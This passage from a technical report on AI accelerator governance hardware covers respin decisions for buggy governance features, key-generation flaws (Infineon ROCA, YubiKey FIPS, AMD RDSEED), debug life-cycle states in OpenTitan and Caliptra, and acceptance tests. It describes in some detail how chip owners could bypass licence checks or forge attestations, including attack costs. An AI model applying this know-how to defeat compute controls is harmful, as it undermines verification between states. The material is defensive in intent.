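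A security bug then forced another respin. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Talks Sapphire Rapids Respin, Granite Rapids Power-On, AWS Deal* reported that Intel had to correct the design, tape out a new stepping and repeat its usual testing, which delayed the volume launch. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, told investors that the company had not been shipping at the quality and security levels it needed.

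Wccftech's *Intel Sapphire Rapids Xeon CPU Production Woes Moves Launch To Early 2023* includes a leaked list of 12 steppings, from A0 to E5. In the usual naming convention, a new letter means a full respin and a new number means a change to the metal layers. The list would therefore imply four full respins and seven metal-layer changes.

Intel's errata list for the processor shows E5 as one of the steppings on sale. When Intel first published the list in February 2023, its numbering had apparently reached 81. By September 2025 it had reached 151, an average of more than two new errata a month. A verifying state that approved the chip at launch would have had to keep reconsidering that decision, because any new erratum might affect the feature.

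### A rule for governance features

The right repair depends on who gains from the bug and whether the repair relies on the broken part. If a bug only harms honest owners, they will install a patch or follow a workaround, and the manufacturer can treat it much like any other bug. If it lets owners evade the governance feature, the manufacturer has to assume they will look for it and repeatedly try to exploit it. Keeping the bug secret is not a good defence, because the verifying state needs the errata list to judge the chip, and under a treaty between rivals each state may verify some chips and own others.

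A patch can close a loophole only if a sound part of the chip enforces it. This rules out patches for serious flaws in three places:

- If the boot ROM's signature check is faulty, an owner can load altered firmware in place of the patch.
- If the fuse logic misreads the life-cycle state or the oldest permitted firmware version, the chip may reopen its debug ports or go back to the version that the patch replaced.
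- Key derivation is the calculation that turns a secret stored in the chip into its device key. An owner who can work out the key can sign a report that the patch is running when it isn't.

In each case, the verifying state can no longer use a chip's signed reports to tell whether it has been patched. The manufacturer then has to either order a respin or accept that nobody should trust those chips again.

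A metal-layer respin may be enough, because designers often put the boot ROM's contents in a layer they can change cheaply. Some chips also have fuses that replace small pieces of ROM code, which helps if the factory can blow them before sale and the fuse logic is sound. Neither method helps much with chips that owners already have. For those, the verifying state has to disregard the signed reports and rely on physical inspection, or insist on replacements.

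The table applies the rule to some typical bugs.

| Bug | Who gains | Chips not yet sold | Chips already sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A status register gives the wrong error code | Nobody | Document it | Document it |
| The chip refuses a valid licence after a power cut | Nobody | Firmware patch | Firmware patch or workaround |
| The meter undercounts in one power state, but firmware can correct the total | The owner | Patch that the chip enforces | Same patch, and no trust in chips that cannot prove they run it |
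| The meter undercounts and firmware cannot detect it | The owner | Respin | Assume the largest possible undercount |
| The fuse logic sometimes locks a chip permanently | Nobody | Respin if lockouts exceed an agreed rate | Replace locked chips |
| The boot ROM accepts altered firmware | The owner | Respin | Permanent distrust |
| An owner can work out the device key | The owner | Respin | Permanent distrust |

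Under a licensing scheme, the last two rows allow some exceptions if exploiting the flaw takes weeks of laboratory work on each chip. The verifying state should decide whether to grant one, using its own estimate of how quickly the attack would get cheaper.

### Why a vendor would rather switch the feature off

A respin costs the vendor money, while most of the benefit goes to the verifying state. In the example above, the vendor would have to hold back $9 billion of sales to repair a feature few of its customers wanted. The bug may also appear in a project that is already late, as three-quarters were in the 2024 survey.

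Switching the feature off is easy by comparison. Engineers often build in a control, known as a chicken bit, that can disable a new function if it proves faulty. They also know from bring-up that the chip runs without its security functions. The vendor can then call the measure temporary and promise to turn the feature on in a later update. Some Intel customers were running early Sapphire Rapids chips before the corrected stepping was ready, and Tom's Hardware suggested that those chips might have had some features turned off. A cloud company can reasonably accept disabled features on its own machines. But if a governance feature were disabled, the owner could use the chip without restriction until the update arrived and would have a strong incentive not to install it.

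Poor performance creates a similar temptation. A later AmpereOne core supported memory tagging, which catches some of the memory errors that attackers exploit, but a bug significantly slowed some of the operations that used it. If a governance feature slowed a chip in the same way, both the vendor and its customers would have a reason to ask for a waiver.

The regulator may want to grant a waiver if the law requires the feature by a certain date and the only new chips have a faulty version, because refusing could block sales of a whole generation. Officials would be under less pressure if they and the vendor had agreed before first silicon which kinds of bug require a respin and who classifies them. They could also treat any chip with the feature disabled as a chip without it, and limit each waiver to listed serial numbers and a fixed period. The chicken bit, which disables the feature, should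 stop working before sale, since an owner who found it could use it too. The vendor's launch plan should include time for at least one respin, because only about one in twenty projects in the 2026 survey avoided one.

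## Testing random number and key generation

If a chip generates its private key from too few possibilities, or by a method that leaves a pattern, the chip's owner can calculate the key from the public key or a few signatures, without extracting it from the chip. The owner can then use another computer to impersonate the chip. A firmware patch can't repair this flaw.

### From physical noise to a device key

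Digital logic gives the same result every time it starts from the same state, so a chip needs a physical process, called the noise source, to produce numbers that nobody can predict. This might be slight irregularity in an oscillator's timing, which a circuit samples and turns into raw bits. *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation*, a standard from the US agency NIST, describes the next steps. Health tests check the raw bits for signs that the source has failed. A conditioning step then compresses many slightly predictable bits into fewer, less predictable ones. These form the seed for a deterministic generator, an algorithm that expands it into as many random-looking numbers as the chip needs.

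Key generation turns some of those numbers into a key. For elliptic-curve signatures, the private key is essentially a random number within a given range. For RSA, an older method, the chip has to find two large secret primes, *p* and *q*, and publish their product, *N*.

NIST measures unpredictability by min-entropy:

*H* = −log<sub>2</sub>(*p*<sub>max</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>max</sub> is the probability of the most likely output. A fair coin has a min-entropy of one bit, and a perfect 32-bit random number has 32. If one value came up a tenth of the time, the 32-bit number would have only 3.3 bits of min-entropy, however evenly the other values were spread. NIST warns that no later component can make up for a noise source that fails.

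OpenTitan is a useful example because its design is public. Its *Theory of Operation* describes four health tests. One checks for a stuck bit, another for too many ones or zeros, and a third for four-bit values that appear too often. The last checks for sequences such as 01010101, which has as many ones as zeros but is easy to predict. By default, the circuit tests 2,048 raw bits at a time and compresses them into a 384-bit seed. If two successive batches fail, it stops supplying seeds and raises an alert.

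OpenTitan can also supply a first seed more quickly after a reset by testing only 384 bits and skipping the conditioning. At the expected rate of 50,000 raw bits a second, this takes 8 milliseconds, while the full start-up test takes 82. The quick seed may be useful for booting, but saving less than a tenth of a second is not a good reason to make a permanent device key from it.

Engineers often run statistical tests on a generator's final output, but passing them does little to show that the output is unpredictable. A chip that encrypted the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on would pass, even though anyone who knew the encryption key could predict every output. According to the abstract of NIST's statistical test suite, no set of such tests can certify a generator. In April 2022, NIST decided to revise the suite, partly to reject its use for assessing cryptographic generators.

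### A shortcut in Infineon's prime numbers

In January 2017, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and two partner organisations found a flaw in RSA keys made by chips from Infineon, a large German supplier of security hardware. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, showed that every prime had the form

*p* = *k* · *M* + (65537<sup>*a*</sup> mod *M*)

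The chip generated *k* and *a* at random. *M* was a fixed number for each range of key lengths. For a 2048-bit key, it was the product of the first 126 primes (2 × 3 × 5 × ...).

The formula was probably meant to save time. A chip finds a prime by trying one random candidate after another, and most of them are divisible by some small prime. No power of 65537 is divisible by any of the primes in *M*, so a candidate of this form isn't either, and the chip has fewer to reject.

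But *M* is nearly as long as the prime itself, which leaves little room for randomness. In a 512-bit key, each prime is 256 bits long but has only 99 bits of randomness, 37 from *k* and 62 from *a*. Even with a perfect noise source, the key would be weak, because the algorithm used too few of the random bits available.

To break a key, the researchers used Don Coppersmith's method, which recovers a whole prime from about half of its bits. A guess at *a* gives the remainder of *p* divided by *M*, which serves as the known half, and the method then finds *k*. There are far too many values of *a* to try, but *M* is larger than the method requires. The researchers replaced it with a smaller divisor of *M*, so many values of *a* gave the same remainder and far fewer guesses covered them all.

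| RSA key length | Longest time on one processor core | Highest cloud price in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 1.9 hours | $0.06 |
| 1024 bits | 97 days | $76 |
| 2048 bits | 141 years | $40,305 |
| 3072 bits | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> years | Out of reach |
| 4096 bits | 1.3 billion years | Out of reach |

The average cost is half as much, and an attacker can divide the work among many processors. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* estimates that 600 processors would need a month on average to break a 2048-bit key. Cloud fees would have been about $20,000 per key, so imitating an accelerator would have cost about two-thirds as much as buying a $30,000 H100. An attacker with spare processors could have done it for much less, since the electricity cost at most $944 per key.

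Infineon says that the method dates from 2000 and that the company started using it about ten years later, after thorough reviews. Germany's information security office then certified it. Nemec and colleagues traced the flawed code to 2012 at the latest, so the flaw went unnoticed for at least about five years. They found it without seeing the code, by studying a large collection of keys exported from the chips. When they divided the primes by small numbers, some remainders appeared more often than they should. Tests of the random number generator would have missed this because the pattern appeared only in the finished keys.

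The pattern is also easy to recognise in a public key, because dividing *N* by *M* also leaves a power of 65537. Checking a key takes microseconds, and a random 512-bit key has only a 1 in 2<sup>154</sup> chance of matching by accident. The check helps users find weak keys and attackers choose targets.

The researchers estimated that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices. Their disclosure page, *ROCA* (2017), reports about 760,000 confirmed weak keys. They also checked 41 laptop models for weak Trusted Platform Modules, security chips that can sign attestations for a PC, and found the flaw in 10. According to Infineon, the permanent key in each module was safe because the factory had made it by a slower method. Keys the module generated later could be weak. An attacker who broke one used for attestation could forge a report that the PC was running approved software.

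### How Estonia repaired its identity cards

Estonians use their identity cards to sign documents, vote online and log in to thousands of services. Nemec and colleagues told Infineon about the flaw on 1 February 2017, but Estonia's government heard about it from them on 30 August, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017). The flaw affected almost 750,000 cards issued since October 2014. The authority restricted access to its database of public keys to make attacks harder and began work on a repair.

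Luckily, the cards also contained software for elliptic-curve keys, which didn't have the flaw, so engineers could switch cards to that algorithm by remote update. According to Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, the engineers settled on this idea quickly because there were few alternatives, and spent most of their time developing and testing it. They still had to skip the usual trial period. In ERR News's *18,000 people unable to update their ID cards remotely*, an official said to expect about 10% of remote updates to fail.

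On 3 November, after the researchers had published their method, Estonia suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards. By the end of March 2018, people had renewed 494,000 cards. *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018), from the authority, puts this at 95% of the cards in electronic use. The government revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 other cards. It knew of no case in which anyone had exploited the flaw.

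In *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), the authority put the worldwide total at a billion chips or more, far above the researchers' minimum. It also said that the damage in Estonia would have been much worse without the spare cryptographic software. AI chip designers could include a second signature algorithm for the same reason, but it would help them less because the owner of an accelerator, unlike an Estonian cardholder, may prefer a broken key. An owner who had already calculated the old key could use it to register a new key that was never inside the chip. The verifying state would therefore need other proof that the new key belonged to a genuine chip, such as a second factory-made key that the flaw did not affect.

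### Leftover test data in the YubiKey FIPS

A YubiKey is a small USB device that people use to log in and sign files. Its maker, Yubico, sells a FIPS series that is certified under a US government standard, and these devices test themselves whenever they power up. Yubico's *Security advisory YSA-2019-02* (2019) explains that in two firmware versions, these tests left predictable data in a buffer that should have held random numbers. The device used this data in its first operations, then refilled the buffer with random numbers. Yubico's other products did not have the flaw.

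In the faulty YubiKeys, up to 80 predictable bits hardly weakened a 2048-bit RSA key, but they were a serious problem for ECDSA, a common elliptic-curve signature method. Every ECDSA signature needs a fresh secret number, and anyone who learns that number can calculate the private key. Up to 80 of the number's 256 bits were always the same, so an attacker could combine several signatures to recover the key. Four might be enough in principle, since together they would reveal up to 320 bits of information about a 256-bit key.

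The owner of an accelerator would be especially well placed to carry out the attack, because they control the power supply and could restart the chip repeatedly, collecting the first signed reply each time. The flaw could also defeat offline licences that depend on a fresh nonce. In one YubiKey function, all eight bytes of a random challenge could be predictable just after power-up, which allowed an attacker to replay an old response.

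Yubico found the problem itself in mid-March 2019, had corrected firmware ready by 30 April and published its advisory on 13 June. It replaced customers' devices, and by June it estimated that most of the affected ones had been replaced or soon would be. The faulty versions lost their certification, and the corrected one had to go through certification again. Yubico knew of no attacks. The advisory doesn't give the date the faulty versions went on sale, so it's unclear how long the flaw went unnoticed.

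Engineers could easily miss such a flaw if they collected millions of random bits after a single power-up, because only the first 80 would be wrong. Restarting the device 30 times and comparing the first outputs would reveal it. A truly random bit has less than a one in 500 million chance of coming out the same all 30 times.

NIST's validation process includes a restart test, but it would not have caught this flaw either. As NIST's John Kelsey explains, evaluators collect a million successive samples from the noise source, then the first 1,000 samples after each of 1,000 restarts. In *Care and Feeding of the SP800-90B Statistical Tests*, Hill describes how they arrange the restart samples in a grid and count how often the most common value appears in each row and column. A value that is too common in one column suggests the source starts up in a similar way each time. Hill found that good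 noise sources fail this test more often than expected, so engineers should investigate a failure before they blame the source. The samples come straight from the noise source, but Yubico's fault was in a buffer further along, so engineers also need to record the numbers the chip uses to make keys and signatures.

Engineers should do this on many chips, because noise sources vary with manufacturing, temperature and voltage. The testing company UL (2019) asks for at least 100 million samples instead of NIST's one million, because a single estimate shows little about how much the results vary. Collecting 100 million four-bit samples would take a little over two hours per chip at OpenTitan's expected speed. The restart test need not take extra time, because the test plan for a licence check already includes a million power cuts on 100 chips, and engineers could record the first random numbers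 after each one.

### AMD's false success signal

RDSEED is a processor instruction that gives software a random number to use as a seed. It also sets a flag to show whether it succeeded, because the noise source sometimes can't produce randomness fast enough and the software has to try again. In October 2025, the Linux developer Gregory Price (2025), in *[PATCH] x86/amd*, reported that AMD's Zen 5 processors could return zero while signaling success. This happened in more than 10% of the apparently successful calls. A correct 32-bit version would return zero about once in 4.3 billion calls.

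Price triggered the fault by running two tasks on each core, one that called RDSEED continuously and another that helped keep about 90% of the memory busy. AMD (2025) confirmed that the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of the instruction were faulty and the 64-bit form was not, and rated the flaw as high severity. It affected desktop, laptop, server and embedded processors. The first Zen 5 processors had gone on sale in mid-2024, a little over a year before the flaw was publicly reported.

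If a program built 256-bit keys from eight of these 32-bit numbers, and each number had a 10% chance of being zero, independently of the others, 57% of the keys would contain at least one block of zeros and one in 100 million would be all zeros. The failures might well have come in bursts, when the memory was busy, which would make an all-zero key much more likely.

AMD released a microcode patch for its main server processors on 28 October, 12 days after Price's report. Patches for other models followed until late December. In the meantime, AMD suggested that software use the 64-bit form of RDSEED or treat every zero as a failure. Linux developers chose to disable RDSEED on unpatched processors. According to the discussion of Price's final patch, some desktop computers could then no longer start their graphical interface, because they used software that would not run without the instruction.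 The developer Pavel Machek described this as a choice between a security bug and a broken boot.

Linux's own random number generator was safe on 64-bit systems. But Jason Donenfeld, who maintains it, worried about RDRAND, a related instruction that uses the same noise to seed a deterministic generator. If the seed contained runs of zeros, the output would still look random, so outsiders would have a hard time noticing the problem. In the discussion of an earlier version of Price's patch, AMD's Borislav Petkov replied that RDRAND was unaffected as far as Petkov knew. Donenfeld had to rely on AMD's engineers for the answer. A rival state might not accept having to do so, which is a good reason to let outside testers read the raw noise.

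The fault also shows why engineers need to test the error signals separately. They should make the noise source fall behind by requesting numbers from every core while the memory is busy, and check that every form of the instruction reports the failures. They should also feed stuck or biased bits into the health tests to confirm that the chip stops making keys. OpenTitan has a mode that lets firmware replace the noise with its own bits, but the circuit doesn't raise its usual alert in that mode, so engineers would need another way to test the alert. They also have to disable the mode before sale. Otherwise, someone who controlled the firmware could choose the numbers the chip uses to make its key.

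### How often weak chips share a key

Suppose a fault leaves a chip's key generator with only 40 bits of effective randomness. There are then 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, possible keys. That sounds like plenty for a million chips, but any two of them might match, and a million chips form about 500 billion pairs. The expected number of matching pairs is 500 billion divided by 1.1 trillion, or 0.45. The chance of at least one match is

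1 − *e*<sup>−0.45</sup> ≈ 37%

Two chips with the same private key can each pose as the other. A much greater danger is that an attacker could try every possible key and check each against the public keys of the whole fleet. The table assumes a million chips and an attacker who can try a billion keys a second.

| Effective randomness | Chance that two chips share a key | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
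| 32 bits | Almost certain | 4 seconds |
| 40 bits | 37% | 18 minutes |
| 50 bits | 0.04% | 13 days |
| 60 bits | 1 in 2.3 million | 37 years |

An attacker with 2,000 times as much computing power could finish the last row in a week, even though the fleet would almost certainly contain no shared keys. Comparing public keys is therefore a good way to find a severe fault, but a lack of matches is weak evidence that the generator is sound. If a million keys were all different, the generator would probably have at least about 37 bits of randomness, but a sound elliptic-curve key has about 256. Small samples are even less useful, since the chance of a match among 1,000 chips with the 40-bit fault is about one in two million. The comparison would also probably miss a fault that affected only 1% of the fleet.

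Comparing public keys from different devices costs very little and has found real problems. For RSA keys, evaluators can look for shared primes as well as identical keys, because a quick calculation finds any prime that two public keys have in common. In 2013, Bernstein and colleagues used shared primes as a starting point to break 184 keys from certified Taiwanese identity cards, although nearly half of those keys shared no prime with another. Parsovs (2020), in *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, compared public certificates and found cards that belonged to different people but had the same private key. The manufacturer had made keys outside the cards and copied some of them onto more than one card, so the random number generator was not to blame.

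### A checklist for key generation

NIST's standard assumes that the developer made a good-faith effort, which a rival state can't take for granted. The verifying state should therefore choose the sample chips and run or observe the tests below. Except for the code review, most of this work would take days and could run alongside other validation.

- **Raw noise access:** The manufacturer gives testers a way to read the noise before conditioning. They collect at least 100 million samples per chip, including at the extremes of voltage and temperature, and repeat this after the 1,000-hour life test. The manufacturer permanently closes this access before sale.
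- **Restart tests:** Testers record the first raw samples, and the first numbers that reach key generation and signing, after a million power cycles spread over at least 100 chips. No bit should be stuck, and no 256-bit number should appear twice.
- **Forced failures:** Testers overload the noise source and replace it with stuck or biased bits. The chip must report every failure and must not make a key until the source has recovered.
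- **Review of the key algorithm:** Cryptographers from both sides read the source code, which Infineon did not supply even for certification. They count how many random bits go into each key, then examine a large set of test keys for patterns.
- **Comparison of public keys:** Before each batch ships, the verifying state compares its public keys with those of every earlier chip. For RSA, it also looks for shared primes and known weak patterns such as Infineon's. Any match stops the shipment until engineers find the cause.

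## Opening debug access for testing and closing it before sale

A random device key offers no protection if the chip's owner can read it through a test port. Chips have these ports so that engineers can see what is happening inside the chip. The most common is JTAG, a standard connection that uses a few pins to carry commands from an outside machine. Engineers can use it to halt a processor on the chip and, as OpenTitan describes for its own design, make it run code they inject. They can also use it to operate the scan chains and read the trace buffers.

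Besides recording keys in a trace buffer, an owner with the same access could use scan chains to read out a key, or to load values that make the chip behave as if it had already accepted a licence. The owner could also use a debugger to make the processor skip the licence check. Some on-chip memories have a debugging back door that bypasses the usual limits on what software may read.

The factory uses scan chains to test every unit for manufacturing defects, so the vendor can't leave these circuits out of the chips it sells. The chip itself has to block its owner from using them.

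### From open to closed

Chips usually open and close debug access according to a life-cycle state stored in their fuses. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* describes a public version of this scheme. A new chip is in the raw state, in which its fuses are blank and its processor doesn't run. To test it, the factory has to supply a token, a 128-bit password that moves the chip to the test-unlocked state. All chips of one design share this first token, because a chip with blank fuses can't yet store its own.

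In the test-unlocked state, all the test circuits work. The hardware blocks storage of the chip's root keys at this stage, so there are none to steal. If the factory must send half-tested chips to another site, it can lock them for the journey and unlock them on arrival with a second token.

When testing ends, a third token moves the chip to development, production or production-end. Development chips go to people who write firmware, so the debugger works but scan does not. In production, the processor runs, but the debugger and scan do not work. Production-end is the same, except that nobody can reopen the chip. The factory can write the root keys once the chip is in one of these three states.

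A fourth token, different for every chip, moves a development or production chip into the return-for-analysis state, which reopens it so that the vendor can find out why it failed. The last state, scrap, permanently disables the chip. Moving a chip to scrap requires no token and no consent from the owner, so a government that fears sabotage should find out who can send the command to do it.

| State | What works | Firmware signatures it accepts |
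|---|---|---|
| Raw, test-locked | Only the life-cycle controller | None |
| Test-unlocked | Processor, debugger, scan, memory back door | Test |
| Development | Processor, debugger | Production and development |
| Production, production-end | Processor | Production |
| Return for analysis | Processor, debugger, scan, memory back door | Test |
| Scrap | Only reading out the state | None |

The last column comes from OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)*. Test firmware may skip checks or expose memory, so a production chip has to reject it even though the vendor signed it. But a development chip accepts production firmware, so it would run a customer's software normally, and a buyer who only switched it on would not notice that its debugger still worked.

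A chip can't return to an earlier state, because fuses change only from 0 to 1 and each later state sets more of them. The way the fuses encode these states also makes it harder to reopen a chip by disturbing it as it reads them. The chip hashes each token before comparing it with a stored value, so reading that value doesn't reveal the token.

OpenTitan allows 24 changes of state in a chip's life and counts failed attempts too. The controller records each attempt before it checks the token, so an attacker can't keep a wrong guess from being counted by cutting the power. A chip that went through all eight test-unlocked periods, then production, then return for analysis would use 17 of the 24, which leaves seven for failed attempts. The limit also lets an owner obstruct an inspection by submitting wrong tokens until no attempts remain. Inspectors can read the counter, so they should note its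 value when the chip is delivered and look for unexplained increases.

OpenTitan's test chips also had a shortcut called volatile raw unlock. According to OpenTitan's *Programmer’s Guide*, it opened a blank chip without restarting it or using up an attempt. This was probably useful in bring-up, when the circuit that programs the fuses might not work yet. But the shortcut accepted the hash of the token in place of the token, so anyone who extracted the hash from the chip's logic could have used it to open stolen blank chips. OpenTitan disabled the shortcut for the production design. Engineers turn it on or off when they compile the RTL, so reviewers can check the setting before tape-out.

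### What happens when a chip comes back

Some of the failures most worth investigating will be in the governance feature itself. If a chip in a data centre starts accepting expired licences, the vendor and the verifying state will both want to know why, but the test circuits they would need to find out will be closed.

To reopen debug access on an OpenTitan chip, the vendor supplies a token unique to that chip, and the hardware erases the owner's code and data before granting access. The chip then records its new life-cycle state in its fuses and shuts down until someone restarts it. It can never return to the production state. After the restart, it derives different keys because the life-cycle state is an input to key derivation, so the vendor can't use the opened chip to impersonate its owner.

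These protections also destroy evidence of what caused a failure. Engineers can't freeze the chip when it fails and inspect it, because it has to restart before they can look inside, and by then it has lost its old firmware, data and keys. They have to reproduce the fault under test firmware, which may not trigger it.

The root key also stays in the fuses, and scan works again during analysis. In its description of the test-unlocked state, OpenTitan warns that someone who abuses scan could get around restrictions that apply only to software. Reviewers therefore need to check that scan can't reach the root key, or that the chip has destroyed something else needed to recalculate its production key.

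An accelerator returned for analysis can still train AI models once opened, a further problem that OpenTitan's designers did not have to consider because their small security chip does little useful work in that state. If the test firmware has no licence check, an owner could report chips as faulty, have them opened and use them without restriction. Erasing the keys would not prevent this, because an owner running a secret data centre does not need attestation. The return-for-analysis state should therefore slow the accelerator in hardware. Engineers may need full speed to reproduce a fault, but only for short bursts, while training takes weeks.

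### Choosing who can open a sold chip

The vendor can avoid these problems by putting every chip it sells in production-end. Engineers would have to study faults from the outside or reproduce them on other chips, and would never explain some of them. This would stop anyone from secretly opening a chip through its official test access, but it would also stop an inspector who suspected a back door.

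A less drastic option is to unlock debug access temporarily for someone who proves they have permission. OpenTitan rejected this for production chips. Its designers would have had to limit each unlock by time and number of restarts, and they thought it too dangerous that an outsider could take over the chip without its processor detecting it.

Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for larger chips, does allow it. AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia have contributed to its specification, so its approach may well reach AI accelerators. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025) gives the procedure:

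1. Someone with physical access sets a particular pin before the chip starts.
2. The hardware clears its working copies of the device secrets before any debug port opens.
3. The engineer asks for one of up to eight levels of access, and the chip replies with its identifier and a random nonce.
4. The engineer signs the reply with two keys, one of them designed to withstand quantum computers.
5. The chip checks those keys against a hash in its fuses, checks the signatures, and opens the level requested.

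CHIPS Alliance's main Caliptra specification (2025) lets a chip opened for debugging return to its locked state after a full restart, so the original secret apparently stays in the fuses. The chip's certificates record its life-cycle state and whether its debug port is open, so a remote verifier can reject a chip whose port is still open.

However, the company that builds Caliptra into an accelerator decides what most of the eight debug levels open, so reviewers who read only the open-source code can't tell whether any level switches off the licence check. The state names can also mislead them. In OpenTitan, production-end means that nobody can reopen the chip, but Caliptra's hardware specification allows authenticated unlock in a state with the same name.

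Permission to debug a chip can also last too long. Silicon Labs' *Debug Unlock*, the chipmaker's guide for its customers, describes how a company can give an outside engineer a token that keeps working after every restart. To revoke the token, the company has to get the chip back and make it generate a new challenge. Caliptra avoids this by issuing a new nonce for each request.

The main weakness of authenticated unlock for a treaty is that one party holds the signing keys. A vendor could open chips for a friendly owner, or its government could order it to open a foreign owner's chips. Designers could require two signatures on the same nonce, which should come from the state that owns the chips and the state that verifies them, since a vendor and an owner from the same country might cooperate to cheat. The vendor's engineers would still do the analysis, with both states watching.

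| Option | Cost to the vendor | Cost to the owner | Cost to a treaty inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent closure | Some faults stay unexplained | A replacement may have the same fault | No way to look inside a suspicious chip |
| Unlock by the vendor | Must guard signing keys for as long as the chips are in use | Must trust the vendor and its government | Must trust the vendor not to help the owner, and confirm that opened chips are locked again |
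| Unlock by two states | Slower analysis, and none if either state refuses | Needs the rival's consent to investigate its own faulty chips | Must guard a signing key and attend each analysis |

The best compromise is probably to close debug access permanently on most chips and leave a few in each batch that can be opened with two signatures. The two states would choose those chips at random and run them alongside the others. This would help them investigate faults that affect a whole batch, but not faults confined to a single chip. It would also limit the damage if someone stole both signing keys.

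### Leftover access in finished products

These procedures cover only the test access that designers remember to include. Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023), of the security company Kaspersky, explained how attackers had broken into iPhones, including those of Kaspersky's own researchers. The campaign, called Operation Triangulation, used four previously unknown vulnerabilities. Recent iPhones have a hardware barrier that protects the most sensitive memory even from an attacker who can write to the rest. The attackers bypassed it through hardware registers that Apple's firmware did not use. The method worked on five generations of iPhone chips, and the researchers found the same hardware feature in a Mac chip.

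Some of the registers belonged to debug hardware for the graphics coprocessor. The purpose of the others, which did the writing, is less clear. The researchers first guessed that Apple or its factory had used them for debugging or testing, or had included them by mistake. They reconsidered in January 2024, after the hardware hacker Hector Martin recognised that what had looked like a secret hash was an error-correcting code.

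The researchers also do not know how the attackers learned about the registers. They searched Apple's firmware and public source code and found no mention of the unidentified ones. An earlier release may have revealed them by accident. One of the researchers had previously broken into PlayStation Blu-ray drives through registers that still worked after Sony's firmware stopped using them. The older firmware showed how to use them.

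Kaspersky (2023) reported the hardware feature to Apple, which blocked it in a software update. Larin and colleagues found that the update stops software from reaching the registers and that Apple had disguised the labels on the blocked addresses. This repair is reasonable for a phone whose owner wants protection, but an accelerator would have to enforce the block itself.

The technique is still useful to attackers. Kaspersky (2026) reported in March that an attack kit called Coruna contained an updated version of the exploit. According to Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, other researchers had also developed their own exploits without seeing the original code. If a governance feature had a similar leftover, at first only its discoverer might be able to exploit it, but later any owner who read a published report might too.

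### What goes wrong in a hurry

A vendor with a deadline may send customers early samples before the final fuse settings are ready. OpenTitan's *SoC Debug Control (soc_dbg_ctrl)* treats unfused pre-production chips as a separate category, on which engineers can use scan and freeze or dump the contents of memory arrays. Development chips are less open but run production firmware. Customers have little reason to return either kind when the finished product arrives, and 2,000 such accelerators would be enough for a serious training cluster outside the licensing scheme.

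Debug logic also tends to change late, because engineers learn from the first samples what access they need. Between its engineering samples and its production design, OpenTitan added a way to turn on the debugger later in the boot of development chips, rewired the signals that acknowledge a request to open a returned chip, and gave the test, development and return states different constants for deriving keys. These were probably all improvements, but tests on the engineering samples could not have covered them. The debug module had already been tested less than most of the chip. OpenTitan sent it to the first tape-out under a waiver, with only 72% of its tests passing.

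The step that closes the chip is easy to leave until last. One version of OpenTitan's manufacturing test plan had detailed tests for locking and unlocking chips between rounds of testing, but none yet for the token that takes a chip out of test mode. The project may still have tested the token before production. But engineers can do months of useful work on open chips without trying it, and a team that is behind schedule may first use it on chips meant for customers.

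A locked chip can also behave differently from an open one. When debugging is off, parts of OpenTitan suppress errors they would otherwise report. Firmware that responded correctly to such an error on an open chip might not detect it on a locked one. The licence tests described earlier are therefore incomplete until engineers repeat them on production chips in their final state.

### Acceptance tests

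The verifying state should choose the chips and either run these tests or watch them. Repeating the licence tests would take just under three weeks if nothing failed, and the other laboratory work could run at the same time. The design review has to come before tape-out.

1. Reviewers from both sides use the RTL to list every register and test circuit, with the life-cycle states in which each one works and who can reach it. They don't approve the design while any entry lacks an explanation. They also check that shortcuts for test chips are switched off.
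2. Testers try every change of state, permitted or forbidden, with correct tokens, wrong tokens and tokens from other chips. They make most of these attempts in emulation, where they can reset the fuses, and repeat a selection on at least 100 real chips. The chips must refuse every forbidden change.
3. Testers with full control of the pins and host software try to use the debugger, scan chains, trace buffers and memory back doors of locked chips. Some response is normal, because CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* keeps the port to the life-cycle controller open in every state. That port must not lead to anything else without a valid token.
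4. Testers also try to read every address that the owner's software could reach. At a million reads a second, a 64-gigabyte range takes about five hours. Any response from an address missing from the reviewers' list needs an explanation, although this test can't show what a hidden register does.
5. Testers fill several chips with known keys and data, open them for analysis, and search every memory and scan chain. They must not find any of the keys or the owner's data, and the accelerator must stay within its reduced speed.
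6. The factory reads the life-cycle state of every chip before shipment, and the verifying state checks 3,000 of them at random. If all 3,000 are closed, it can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of the rest are open.
7. Engineers repeat the licence tests on locked production chips, using the firmware that customers will receive.
8. The vendor accounts for every unfused, development and returned chip by serial number. Inspectors see each one or evidence of its destruction, and count any missing chip as an accelerator without the governance feature.

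## Provisioning device keys and protecting signing keys

Closing the debug ports protects the device key inside a chip, but a governance feature also relies on signing keys stored elsewhere. The vendor or a treaty body holds these keys and uses them to approve firmware, issue licences or certify that a device key belongs to a genuine chip. Someone who steals a signing key may be able to defeat the feature on every chip, whereas a stolen device key only lets them impersonate one.

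| Stolen key | What the thief can do | Reach | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device key | Pose as that chip | One chip | Stop accepting its certificate |
| Firmware-signing key | Install firmware with no licence check | Every chip that accepts the key | Switch the chips to a spare key, if they have one |
| Licence-signing key | Issue unlimited licences | Every chip that accepts the key | Switch the chips to a spare key, if they have one |
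| Certificate-signing key | Make an ordinary computer pass as an accelerator | Every verifier that accepts the key | Issue new certificates from the factory's records |

Attestation can still work after a firmware signing key is stolen. In the Caliptra design from CHIPS Alliance, the chip hashes its firmware at start-up and combines the hash with its own secret to derive the key that signs its reports. A chip running forged firmware derives a different key, so it can't sign reports as if it were running the approved version. A verifying state would notice this if it requested a report. An offline licence doesn't involve a report, so forged firmware can skip the licence check undetected.

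### Putting a key into each chip

Provisioning takes roughly five steps:

1. The chip generates its own secret, or a machine at the factory generates one and sends it to the chip.
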